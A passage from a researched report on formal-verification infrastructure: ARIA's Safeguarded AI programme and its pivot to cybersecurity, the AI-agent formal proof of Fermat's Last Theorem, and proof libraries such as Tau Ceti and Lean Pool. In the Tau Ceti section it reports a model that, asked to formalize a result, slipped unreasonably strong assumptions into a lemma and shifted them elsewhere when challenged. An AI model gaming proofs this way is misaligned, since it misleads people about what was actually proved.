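The second part of the toolkit is a database where AI agents can store models, specifications and proofs. People write Lean proofs in text files, and tools such as GitHub compare versions line by line. Ammann argues that this won't suit many agents working in parallel on proofs that may be orders of magnitude larger than today's.

Suppose a cable in a model of the grid can carry 100 megawatts. One agent connects a 60-megawatt wind farm to it, while another, working on its own copy of the model, connects a 50-megawatt solar farm. Each change alone is within the limit, and a tool that compares lines of text might accept both. The planned database would require a proof that the merged model stays within the limit. No such proof exists, because the two farms together could supply 110 megawatts, so the database would reject the merge and report which limit it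 broke.

The database is also meant to recheck only what a change affects, and to record failed attempts so that other agents can learn from them. Each agent would have a local copy, so it wouldn't have to wait for the others. In its February 2025 call for proposals, ARIA asked for support for several existing proof formats, including Lean's and those of automatic solvers. This would let users bring in work they already have, but somebody would have to update the database when those formats change.

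A bug like the ones in Lean's kernel would be especially harmful in a shared database, since many agents could build on one false theorem before anybody noticed.

### Who audits the specifications, and who chooses them

The third part of the toolkit is a set of interfaces to help people write and check models and specifications. These should turn an expert's informal description into a formal one and help find edge cases and assumptions that the expert might have missed. Once a system is in use, they should compare incoming measurements with the model and warn people if the two disagree. This helps guard against a wrong world model, though a warning may come too late to prevent an accident.

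ARIA planned to judge the interfaces by reviews from the programme's other teams. This should produce tools that those teams like, but an engineer at an electricity company may need something quite different.

A fourth group works on law, politics and ethics. ARIA (2024) offered these teams £3.4 million over up to 18 months, with another £1 million planned for studying the effects on society. ARIA chose six projects:

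- Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI studies AI systems that follow the law.
- Markus Brill at Warwick studies how to combine different people's safety preferences.
- Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on public deliberation about specifications.
- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute want to develop better formal models of society.
- Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations looks at how organisations that develop advanced AI should govern themselves.
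- Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang study how to verify an AI system without revealing private information.

The last project matters because a company may want to prove to a regulator that its system is safe without handing the system over. The regulator needs to know that the proof is about the system the company actually uses.

These grants were due to start in March 2025, so an 18-month project would have ended around September 2026, the month the first cybersecurity projects were due to start. The people who studied whose preferences a specification should reflect may therefore have moved on by the time anyone needs their help with that question.

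### How the plan changed

The largest single award in the original plan was £18 million for the machine learning team. ARIA intended to give it to one nonprofit, which would also have had to set an example in security and governance. ARIA (2025) first offered to pay up to five teams, with one or two full-time people each, to spend three and a half months writing proposals, which is at most about three person-years of work. Other teams could apply but had to prepare at their own expense.

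In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview dated 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explains what happened. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluator METR showed the same trend. He now thought ordinary models would soon be able to do much of what the £18 million team was supposed to develop. Close to the deadline of 1 October 2025, he told colleagues he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible but quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

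ARIA moved the £18 million to the toolkit. Dalrymple now wanted the toolkit to be useful for checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as physical systems.

A few months later ARIA also dropped its second call for applications in fields such as energy and transport. ARIA explained on the programme's web page that the demonstrations were meant to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots. This plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might still decide not to release their riskiest models to the public, which ARIA now considered false. It expected to do more good in cybersecurity, where the need was urgent.

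Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before its launch, took over as director. Her new thesis, published in May 2026, gives the speed of AI progress as one reason for the changes. The other is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

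That second reason changes the programme's purpose from keeping powerful AI systems inside provable limits, with the consent of the countries developing them, to mainly protecting other systems from attackers who have powerful AI. Proofs can help with this without anyone else's agreement, because a company can install a verified program on its own. But a secure network doesn't make an AI system's decisions safe, which is what the gatekeeper was supposed to do.

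Dalrymple's forecast about AI has held up well for software. AI agents have since written and verified a compression library in Lean, and Microsoft uses them for much of the proof work on SymCrypt. It is less clear whether ordinary AI models can do the cancelled team's other work, which included helping experts model complicated physical systems and training controllers that are easy to verify. Several theory projects still deal with neural controllers, but ARIA no longer plans to pay one large team to make the whole process work.

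### The money and the cybersecurity call

ARIA has published these amounts:

| Part | Money | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Not given | 22 projects |
| Database and interfaces | £14.2 million | 3 to 6 planned |
| Law, politics and ethics | £3.4 million, plus £1 million planned | 6 |
| Machine learning | £18 million, moved to the toolkit | None |
| First applications | Not given | 9 |
| Cybersecurity | £22 million | 8 projects |

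Even without the planned £1 million, these add up to £57.6 million. That would leave only £1.4 million of the £59 million for 22 theory projects and nine application teams, which can't be right. ARIA may have spent less than it announced on some parts, or the programme may now cost more than £59 million.

The cybersecurity call, which opened on 20 May 2026, had two tracks. ARIA wanted three to six "Blue Teams" to build important software and prove it secure, for about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. It also wanted one independent "Red Team" to attack the results, for £2 million to £3 million.

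The teams work in eight-week cycles. Blue Teams build and verify for six weeks, the Red Team attacks for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The Red Team can watch the Blue Teams' work throughout, so it has time to plan. But one week is very little time to attack all the Blue Teams' systems unless AI does much of the attacking. HACMS gave its attackers six weeks for each test.

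ARIA suggested targets such as the software that decides which devices may join a private network, or a server for SSH, the standard way to log in to remote computers. It was also interested in systems that run AI models, and in proof checkers, because AI systems searching for proofs would find any flaw in a checker. Two months later, people using AI found the first of the summer's bugs in Lean's kernel.

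The call argues that defenders should eventually have the advantage in this kind of security. An attacker who can only send data to a program succeeds by making it do something its designers didn't intend. If the designers have specified everything the program may do, and proved that it does nothing else, the attacker can't succeed. This argument doesn't cover attacks that exploit staff who give away passwords, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or secrets that leak through physical signals. It also assumes that the specification is complete. ARIA acknowledges that a specification may have gaps, which is why it pays for a Red Team.

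The budgets show how AI has changed the cost of verification. ARIA expected a typical Blue Team to have only two to four people but spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle. A team that started in September 2026 has time for about seven cycles, so its computing could cost £1.4 million, roughly half its award.

By late November 2026 ARIA had chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. It hadn't named the teams on the programme's page, but their work ranges from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its call, ARIA had expected the Red Team to deal with three to five Blue Teams at once. Even if the Red Team is one of the eight projects, the other seven are more than that.

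More teams may join. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October as the next cut-off for Blue Team proposals, with answers due on 30 November. ARIA reviews applications every quarter but may fund nobody in a given round. All projects must finish by the end of November 2027, so a team that starts in January has time for about five cycles.

### Who looks after the toolkit after 2027

Ammann hopes that other people will build the most important applications after the programme ends. They will need a toolkit that still works, and her thesis lists its upkeep as an open question, including who will maintain it, write its documentation, set its standards and bring in contributors.

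ARIA's 2025 call requires software for the database and interfaces to carry both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, which let anyone use and change it, including in commercial products. Developers must also promise not to use patents against users. So another organisation could take over the software without asking permission, as seL4's developers did when Data61 dropped them.

The cybersecurity teams own the software they write but must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team hasn't tried to sell or deploy its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code openly. This stops a team from leaving useful software unused, but it doesn't provide anyone to maintain it. ARIA does consider maintainability when it judges the results.

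ARIA has also promised to turn the toolkit into "open, usable infrastructure" and to help the cybersecurity teams find users and investors. But it doesn't seem to have named an organisation to maintain the toolkit, or set aside money for the work. The database contracts were due to run for 27 months from June 2025, until about September 2027. Unless ARIA has extended them, the database's developers will finish almost three months before the cybersecurity teams, when those teams might have the most bugs to report.

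### Is it safe to build on a programme that can change so fast?

ARIA was probably right to stop the machine learning award. If Dalrymple expected to reject every applicant, continuing would have wasted their time and his. An ordinary grant agency might have spent the £18 million anyway because it had said it would. ARIA also treated people with contracts fairly. It did not change the toolkit teams' funding or objectives, let the existing application projects finish, and considered extending a few of the best.

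People who had planned for the next stage lost out. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on applications, two of them led from Oxford (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). Another team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of what they do. HASH is still working with companies on the idea, but it can no longer compete for the larger award that was supposed to follow. The developers of the database also had to adjust, because the cancelled team was going to be one of its main users and help define what it should do.

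A change of direction harms research less than infrastructure. A theorem about combining models is still true if ARIA loses interest in power grids. But an electricity company that stores its models in ARIA's database needs someone to fix bugs and keep the format stable for decades, and a director who can redirect £18 million after one conversation can't promise that. ARIA could reassure such users by choosing an organisation to maintain the toolkit permanently before its developers' contracts end, in about September 2027 on the original schedule.

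## Machine-written proof libraries: Fermat's Last Theorem and Tau Ceti

ARIA wants its planned database to let many AI agents work on one large proof at the same time. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked this way on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. In eleven days they produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

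Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was almost two years into a five-year grant to formalize part of the same proof. The agents' version has about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib. Mathlib's reviewers can't read code nearly as fast as agents write it, so Lean's users have started libraries and registries that depend much less on human review.

### Buzzard's five-year plan

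Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, after fixing a gap with Richard Taylor's help. The main papers have about 150 pages but rely on many earlier ones. Buzzard (2026), in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, estimates that the whole argument takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages. That looked like too much to formalize when he applied for the grant in 2023, so he offered to list explicitly a set of results known by the 1980s and prove in Lean that they imply the theorem.

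The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which distributes British government research funding, gave Buzzard a £1 million grant that runs until September 2029. According to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Taylor planned nearly all of the proof's route in discussions with Buzzard, and the route is a modern variant of the original proof.

Buzzard also promised EPSRC that he would add basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and build a document in which people could explore the modern proof. For most of 2025, he and several collaborators worked on defining a space of automorphic forms, which are central to the proof, and showing that the space is finite-dimensional. He could have assumed this result, which mathematicians knew in the 1960s, but he wanted the definitions in Mathlib.

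In April 2026 Buzzard thought definitions would slow AI systems down too. Companies had chosen targets whose definitions were already in Mathlib or took a line or two. For example, Meta had used 13,000 Claude agents to formalize a 700-page combinatorics textbook in a week, for about $100,000. The full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs much more elaborate definitions. When Buzzard asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms, its first attempt was wrong, its second was less wrong and its third was nearly right. He challenged the companies to formalize Mazur's theorem, a result about elliptic curves with a 150-page proof from 1977. He said he couldn't see a path to a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by 2029.

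### How Prove2Me divides a proof among agents

Anthropic's first attempts failed. The company says the agents made some progress, then lost track of what they had done and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, which Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had developed with colleagues at Columbia.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain why many agents can't simply fill the gaps in one shared set of files. The agents get in one another's way, Lean has to recheck whatever depends on a changed file, and all the changes have to go through a single queue. Prove2Me instead stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs. Nobody can alter a statement after publication. An agent that wants to prove a difficult theorem T can proceed like this:

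1. It writes a proof of T that uses two simpler statements, A and B, which nobody has proved yet.
2. A and B appear on the platform as open tasks, each with a description in ordinary language so that agents can find it.
3. Other agents work on A and B in parallel. They can also submit a disproof, which is a proof of the opposite statement.
4. The platform compiles each proof and accepts it only if it proves exactly the published statement. Once A and B have proofs, the proof of T is complete.

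As with Lean's module system, replacing A's proof later doesn't affect the proof of T.

People organise this work into "missions", each with a main theorem, the definitions it needs and some important intermediate results. Whoever proposes a mission must confirm each of these statements individually, but nobody has to check the hundreds or thousands of lemmas that agents add.

The person doesn't have to know Lean, because a second AI agent, which hasn't seen the original mathematics, translates the Lean code back into ordinary notation. The person then compares the translation with the original. In one example, a problem about products of whole numbers, the agent pointed out that the Lean statement didn't require its two sets to be related and allowed either to be empty. An expert reading the code quickly might miss this.

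### The run in August

The agents started on 7 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks. They finished the case they needed at about 9:40 that evening. They completed the whole proof on 17 August.

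The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Peng occasionally suggested priorities, such as proving Mazur's theorem soon. The agents wrote all the other statements and usually checked one another's before starting on a proof, which caught several false ones early. They also corrected one another's plans. On the third day, one agent was relying on a claim that the coefficients of certain series had bounded denominators. Another pointed out that the claim was false, and the first abandoned that approach.

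The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. It has about 10.5 million lines, excluding automatically generated boilerplate. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from flt-regular, an earlier human formalization. Xena's *FLT*, Buzzard's blog post on the result, explains that the new argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards. flt-regular had already covered the smaller odd primes.

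The successful run used about six billion output tokens (a token is a short piece of text) from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the cost at $300,000, based on Fable's list price of $50 per million output tokens. That is about $10 per theorem. Anthropic's own costs are probably lower than its prices, but the $300,000 leaves out the text that the agents read, the failed attempts and the cost of training the model.

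### Buzzard's checks and his verdict

The outside program Comparator also confirmed that the agents had proved Mathlib's statement of the theorem, and the independent checker nanoda rechecked the proof. Because Lean's developers were fixing soundness bugs that same month, Buzzard looked for signs of cheating too. He compiled the proof himself and had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The roughly 100 lines it found only defined a convenient tactic. He considers it extremely unlikely that the agents used a trick.

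Buzzard thinks we learned nothing new about mathematics from the result. He was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, and most number theorists were completely sure. But he was impressed that AI systems could formalize thousands of pages from several fields in eleven days. In a statement for Anthropic, he said the outputs of such systems are "now robust enough to be built upon", since the later parts of this proof depend on many layers of earlier ones.

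Buzzard still has work to do for his grant. Anthropic went beyond what he first promised by also proving the 1980s results, but it used a 1995 account of the original argument, while he is formalizing the modern one. He doubts that the company will build a document to help people explore the proof, and he still has to get his definitions into Mathlib.

### Fifty-one years of review

Anthropic acknowledges that most of its proof is machine-written and not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. It is easy to estimate how long Mathlib would take to absorb that much code:

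- In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard puts Mathlib at 2.3 million lines after nine years, which is about 256,000 lines a year.
- 13 million lines divided by 256,000 is about 51 years.

Mathlib has grown faster recently. Van Doorn announced that it had 2 million lines on 28 October 2025, and *Lean Pool* gives 2.33 million for 21 September 2026. At that pace, 13 million lines would take about 35 years, or 29 without the boilerplate, even if the reviewers did nothing else. On an average day in August, the agents wrote as much Lean as Mathlib had added in more than four years.

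In practice, somebody would shorten the proof before review. Buzzard had suggested in February that AI-written proofs might be ten times as long as an expert's. If AI agents could cut this proof to a tenth of its length, reviewing it would take about five years at Mathlib's average pace.

Mathlib's reviewers were already behind. In September 2026 the library had around 3,000 open pull requests, twice as many as in August 2025, and more than 600 of them were active in the review queue. The project doesn't accept AI reviews, and its reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code.

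### A library with no reviewers

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had thought about this problem in late 2025. They drafted rules for a library called "merely-true", which would take any AI-generated mathematics that was correct, however badly written. thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, quotes the proposal in full. Its main rules were:

- A contribution enters the library automatically if it compiles without gaps or new axioms.
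- Every contributing account must belong to an identifiable person, laboratory or company.
- Contributors may rewrite or delete one another's work.
- Whenever Mathlib moves to a new version of Lean, the organisers delete every file that no longer compiles. They hope that agents will repair and restore the deleted files.

thequantummilkman liked the lack of human review, since any time spent on merely-true would be time taken from Mathlib. But deleting broken files could regularly make large parts of the library vanish. One Lean upgrade in 2026 broke more than two thirds of the projects in Lean Pool, the archive that AI agents repair. Under merely-true's rule, each of those projects would have lost at least one file. thequantummilkman would have kept the statements and marked their proofs as missing.

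In February, before Morrison and Commelin launched merely-true, Buzzard (2026, *sloplib*) asked Lean's users what would be wrong with letting AI systems write and maintain a copy of Mathlib. He admitted he had no coherent argument against it. Mathlib was adding definitions so slowly that AI systems couldn't state the main problems in some fields, and a careless library might add the missing definitions in months.

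Joseph Myers replied that carelessness could compound. If each layer of a theory is ten times too long, a theorem that rests on n layers might need 10ⁿ times as much code. The Fermat proof gives some support to a milder version of this claim. It has roughly 4,300 to 6,500 lines per page of mathematics, using Buzzard's page estimate, while Meta's formalization of a combinatorics textbook has about 190. The gap is partly because research papers leave out more steps than textbooks do.

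Michael Rothgang doubted that speed would help in differential geometry, where finding the right definitions is the hardest part. Chris Birkbeck worried that if an AI system had already proved something badly, people might not bother to write a good version, and anyone who did might get little credit. Bryan Wang, by contrast, thought people would generate the same amount of AI code anyway, and that it would be better to have it in one place than in many diverging repositories.

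Buzzard's question now has a partial answer. In the three weeks to late June, OpenAI's Sol model wrote 1.2 million lines of code for one counterexample, with a single employee, Boris Alexeev, steering it. The Fermat proof followed in August. Because such code already existed, Lean's users could decide only how to organise it.

### How Tau Ceti works

Tau Ceti is much stricter than merely-true. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating it as a single library in which AI systems write all the Lean code but people decide what to write. Mathematicians draw up "roadmaps", mostly in ordinary language, for subjects such as partial differential equations, and other people review them. People also write the instructions, called rubrics, that AI reviewers follow.

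A contributor runs a program that gives an AI agent one task at a time. By default, repairs and reviews come before new work. If the agent writes new mathematics, it submits at most 3,000 added lines at once. Automatic checks look for gaps, forbidden axioms, missing documentation and slow code. AI reviewers then apply separate rubrics for criteria such as correctness, generality and reuse, and either approve the contribution, ask for changes or block it.

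Under the rubrics, reviewers should look for statements that are true for trivial reasons, and for "pushing around the lump in the carpet", where an agent moves a difficulty elsewhere without solving it. Shreyas Srinivas described an example in Buzzard's February discussion, after asking GPT-5.2 to formalize a famous result about computer networks. The model added unreasonably strong assumptions to an important lemma, and when Srinivas objected, it moved them to another lemma or changed the definitions. Models have improved greatly since then, but a proof checker still can't detect this kind of evasion.

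Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions but won't push its code into Mathlib, which protects Mathlib's reviewers from a flood of submissions. Mathlib's contributors may take and rewrite any of Tau Ceti's code, although somebody still has to do the rewriting.

### Lean Pool and Palomar

Lean Pool has lower standards for accepting work than Tau Ceti. Like Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, it collects separate projects that may define the same thing in different ways. It accepts work by both people and AI systems. Of its 211 projects in September 2026, AI systems had written the proofs in 102, people in 70, and both in 39.

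Vasily Ilin, one of Lean Pool's two founders, hopes it will become the place where mathematicians put the formal version of each new paper. It had about 900,000 lines in July, 3.2 million in September and 14.9 million in late November, when it was almost three times the size of the Archive of Formal Proofs. Projects added after September average about 60,000 lines, four times the average of earlier ones, so a few huge projects may account for much of the growth.

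Palomar is a registry that leaves the code where its authors put it. Morrison launched it in August 2026, with support from the Lean FRO and ICARM, an institute for computer-aided mathematics. In *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that people who don't know Lean well can't easily tell whether a repository proves what its author says it does. Palomar checks a fixed version of the code with Lean and nanoda. AI reviewers then judge whether the formal statement matches the author's description, and Palomar publishes their reports. GasStationManager (2026) had proposed something similar in February in *VibeRegistry / slopnet*, except that human experts would approve the statements.

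These projects deal with changes to Lean and Mathlib very differently:

| Project | Size in 2026 | When Lean or Mathlib changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.33 million lines (September) | Contributors repair it |
| Tau Ceti | 1.46 million lines (September) | AI agents repair it |
| Lean Pool | 406 projects, 14.9 million lines (late November) | AI agents repair it, and people oversee the merging |
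| Palomar | No public count found | Authors may submit a new version |
| Prove2Me | 186 missions (September) | Each result stays with the versions it was written for |

The figures for Mathlib and Tau Ceti come from the *Lean Pool* paper, and Lean Pool's November figure is from *Lean Pool*'s web page. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory where Peng works, counted Prove2Me's missions.

### Who pays for the tokens

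Tau Ceti's contributors pay for the AI systems that write their code, whereas Mathlib's contributors give their time. For now the organisers pay for the first checks and reviews of contributions from individuals, although they say "we don't really have a budget even for this". The service they built to review every contribution automatically is switched off, so people start reviews themselves and can use their own AI subscriptions. Eventually the organisers want the largest contributors to provide money, tokens or the use of their own models for everyone's reviews.

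This would put much of the cost on AI companies, which can best afford it, but it would also make the library depend on them. The organisers say they haven't worked out how to help mathematicians who can't pay for AI systems, though getting started may not cost much. In three days, three Anthropic researchers formalized a well-known theorem about sums of three primes using ordinary personal subscriptions.

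Reviewing may turn out to cost as much as writing. Lean Pool's early AI reviews had a median cost of about 20 cents. A newer and more thorough service had a median of $89 over its first six reports, at list prices, and has since been paused for a redesign. Suppose Tau Ceti's organisers wanted to admit code on the scale of the Fermat proof:

- 13 million lines in batches of 3,000 make about 4,300 contributions.
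- At 20 cents each, one round of review would cost less than $900.
- At $89 each, it would cost about $386,000, more than the estimated $300,000 for writing the proof.

Six reports is a very small sample, and Lean Pool's reviewers look at whole projects, which are usually longer than 3,000 lines. Still, the difference between the two prices shows that "AI review" can mean anything from a quick look to a serious investigation.

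### Who checks the definitions

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to check because it involves only whole numbers, powers and addition. Even if an agent defined an automorphic form wrongly somewhere in the 13 million lines, Lean would accept the final theorem only if it followed from the axioms. At worst, a lemma named after Mazur would differ from what Mazur proved. That wouldn't affect Fermat's Last Theorem, but it could mislead anyone reusing the lemma.

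Buzzard had a similar experience in July, when AI systems found a counterexample that settled a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. The Lean file had 1,076 lines, but he needed less than five minutes to confirm that it stated the intended result and that the proof compiled. He could check it this quickly because the statement used only definitions from Mathlib, which had already gone through that library's slow human review.

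The task is much harder when an AI system also writes the definitions. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which only about 43% of the statements that AI systems had proved were faithful to the original mathematics. The rate will differ for other systems and subjects, but a proved statement may not be the intended one.

AI reviewers can catch some of these errors, but it is hard to say how many. Most of Lean Pool's AI reviews approve the submission, and nobody has independently checked whether the verdicts were correct. Tau Ceti's developers have built prototypes in which people and AI systems compare pairs of reviews. These comparisons would at least show which rubrics work better.

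Some mathematicians expect to find errors in definitions by using them. In Buzzard's February discussion, Alex Kontorovich passed on the AI researcher Christian Szegedy's view that "math is robust": if an AI system defines a group wrongly, later theorems about groups will fail, and the system will have to fix the definition. Tau Ceti's organisers also hope to build trust this way. The argument is plausible for definitions that many later theorems use. The Fermat proof would probably have been impossible if its basic definitions had been badly wrong. But a safety specification usually comes at the end of a proof. If it permits something dangerous, a later theorem is unlikely to expose the mistake, so people have to check the specification directly.

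### Why people would still take part

Some of the reasons for contributing to Mathlib disappear when AI systems write the proofs. Tau Ceti's organisers warn that the project isn't particularly relevant to people who enjoy getting Lean to accept a proof or who want to learn to use Lean well. People mostly do the planning. Writing a good roadmap for a large subject takes deep knowledge, and contributors have to learn what kind of instructions produce good results. Experienced mathematicians may enjoy this more than formalizing routine lemmas, but an undergraduate who could have proved a small piece of Carleson's theorem will find it harder to help.

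In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into Mathlib, which people can understand, and a mass of results known to be true but that no human has ever understood. If so, Mathlib's contributors would keep their main motive, organising mathematics well, but might find it harder to get credit.

Doctoral students have the most to lose, because their degrees require original work. Buzzard's student Edison Xie was formalizing part of the local form of class field theory, a major theory from the early twentieth century. The code Sol wrote in June contained hard theorems from the global form, which had seemed a fantasy to Buzzard a year earlier.

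Tau Ceti tries to avoid competing with students. Researchers can register the projects they intend to work on, and Tau Ceti will leave recent research to anyone with a credible plan to formalize it. It won't wait for others to formalize standard material that graduate students in the field would know. But if a student's thesis depends on there being no other formalization of such material, the organisers will try to accommodate the student, and they are willing to delete existing code. A student can't reserve a whole field such as differential geometry. These rules bind only Tau Ceti, so a company could still formalize the same theorem elsewhere.

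### Whether automatic repair solves maintenance

Lean Pool is the best evidence so far. AI agents have brought the whole archive through six changes of Lean version, including the ones that broke more than half of its projects. In the latest upgrade, to the stable version 4.34.0, the archive needed further changes after the agents' first repairs, but it eventually compiled.

Agents have been less successful at making the code smaller. Five sets of clean-ups, some by human contributors, removed about 114,000 lines in total, or 3.5% of the archive's size in September. That is far short of the tenfold reduction that would make the Fermat proof manageable for Mathlib. One set also made the build 5% slower, because a short proof can take Lean longer to check than a long one. Buzzard found that the Fermat proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, even on a machine with 96 processor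 cores, so just testing whether an upgrade has broken it takes a lot of computing time.

Prove2Me and Palomar avoid repairs by keeping each result with the versions of Lean and Mathlib that its author used. This preserves the evidence that a theorem is true, but results that use different versions can't be combined until someone updates them. Rocq's users have the same problem with their packages. Anthropic has put the Fermat proof on GitHub, but there seems to be no public commitment to keep it working with later versions of Mathlib.

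Automatic repair is also safer for proofs than for statements. If an agent replaces a broken proof, Lean checks the new one. But if Mathlib changes a definition, a theorem may still compile with a slightly different meaning, and an agent that only has to make a file compile could add an assumption to the theorem. Tau Ceti therefore reviews repairs before accepting them. Every hour, a program looks for a newer version of Mathlib that builds correctly. Once it chooses one, it keeps that version as the target until agents have repaired the library and the repairs have passed review.

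Those agents run on contributors' accounts, so Tau Ceti could run short of maintainers much as a volunteer project can. Contributors can set their agents to write only new mathematics, but the organisers discourage this because it leaves existing work unattended. The Lean FRO has promised to keep investing in Tau Ceti and Palomar until February 2027. Nobody seems to have said who would look after the roadmaps and rubrics once the FRO's five-year plan ends.

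## Cost, upkeep, incentives and handover compared

The Lean FRO and Safeguarded AI both have end dates and no announced successor. Several older projects have already lost their first funder or employer, and what happened to them gives some idea of what to expect. The costs in this table cover different things, so they can't be compared directly.

| Case | Type of body | Artifact and size | Cost | Who maintains it now | Why people contributed | Handover |
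|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar, Archive of Formal Proofs, Rocq packages | Universities and volunteers | Proof libraries: 3.7 million lines (Mizar), 5.4 million (Archive) | Unknown, mostly part of academic jobs | A committee (Mizar), Isabelle's developers (Archive), authors and volunteers (Rocq) | Publications, free repairs | Munich withdrew its support for Isabelle, but releases continue |
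| Mathlib | Volunteers, with a paid support team | Mathematical library: 2.3 million lines | $5 million for the paid team, volunteers' time unknown | 28 maintainers | Enjoyment, learning, less upkeep of their own projects | Two early leaders gave way to a team |
| seL4 | Government laboratory, then a foundation and a company | Kernel: 8,700 lines of C, over a million lines of proof | $3.1 million for the kernel and first proof | Proofcraft, UNSW and the foundation | Salaries, research | The laboratory dropped the team, which split and carried on |
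| HACMS and DeepSpec | Government research programmes | Tools, vehicle software and connecting proofs, no overall size | About $106 million and $10 million | Separate owners, unclear for several tools | Contracts, research grants | Parts with their own teams did best |
| CompCert and HACL* | Research institute with companies | Compiler: 42,000 lines in an early version. Cryptography: 245,000 lines | No published total found | Inria and AbsInt, Inria and Cryspen | Salaries, research, licence income | Companies took on part of the work |
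| Lean FRO | Focused research organization | Proof assistant with an 8,000-line kernel | At least $12 million in known gifts | Its own staff | Salaries | Due in 2028 |
| Safeguarded AI | Government programme | Toolkit and verified software, unfinished | £59 million | Funded teams | Grants and contracts | Due in late 2027 |
| Fermat proof and Tau Ceti | AI company, and a library incubated by two nonprofits | 13 million and 1.5 million lines | About $300,000 for the Fermat proof's output, Tau Ceti's total unknown | Nobody has publicly committed to the Fermat proof, AI agents repair Tau Ceti | Testing AI systems, planning mathematics | None yet |

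### Effort and money

Person-years per thousand lines of verified code is a reasonable unit of effort for programs, but few projects publish both numbers. Among the eight cases, seL4 has good records and CompCert allows a rough estimate. A recent comparison is xv6, a small operating system for teaching, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

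| Project | Lines of verified code | Person-years | Person-years per 1,000 lines | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first proof with its tools | 8,700 | 20.5 | 2.4 | 23 |
| seL4, first proof without reusable tools | 8,700 | 11.5 | 1.3 | not separated |
| Forecast for a similar new kernel | 8,700 (assumed) | 6 | 0.7 | not given |
| CompCert, 2005 to 2008 | 6,000 | 3 to 9 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5 |
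| xv6 with AI agents | 6,657 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 240 |

CompCert's line counts come from Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Its person-years are estimated from *ProofPeer* (Obua, Fleuriot and colleagues, 2014), which lists one to three people over three years. Multiplying people by years probably overstates the effort. For seL4, *ProofPeer* lists 17 people over five years, and the resulting 85 person-years is almost four times the recorded effort. The seL4 team's own totals also vary with what they include. Trustworthy Systems gives 25 person-years for design, documentation, programming and proof together.

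The figure for xv6 assumes that both authors worked on it full time for 102 days. On that basis, they needed nearly thirty times less effort per line than the seL4 team. They spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions and also paid to rent computers. Unlike the seL4 proof, the xv6 proof covers a file system and several processor cores running at once, but it doesn't show that one process can't leak data to another. Later seL4 proofs do show this under stated conditions.

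Pay varies much less than effort. A full-time year of work cost about $139,000 at seL4, and a Rust maintainer costs $120,000 a year. At the Mathlib Initiative's daily rates, 240 days of reviewing cost between $77,000 and $154,000. The Lean FRO has the highest figure, at up to $333,000. These amounts come from different years and only some include overheads, but the highest is only about four times the lowest. A funder is therefore more likely to get a budget wrong by misjudging how much work a proof needs than by misjudging salaries. Computing can also be a large cost, as in ARIA's cybersecurity projects.

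Cost comparisons with ordinary software depend heavily on what counts as ordinary. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) put seL4 at about five times the cost of good conventional engineering. In a blog post, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, the project's leader (microkerneldude, 2016) put it at two to three times the cost of low-assurance software.

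### Why lines of proof are a poor measure

Within one team, lines of proof are a fair guide to effort. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared person-weeks with lines of proof in nine projects connected with seL4 and found a strong linear relationship, both for projects and for individuals. In the version of this analysis that Klein and colleagues present, size accounts for about 91% of the variation in effort between projects. But when they used individual changes to the proofs instead of whole projects, lines per person-week differed significantly.

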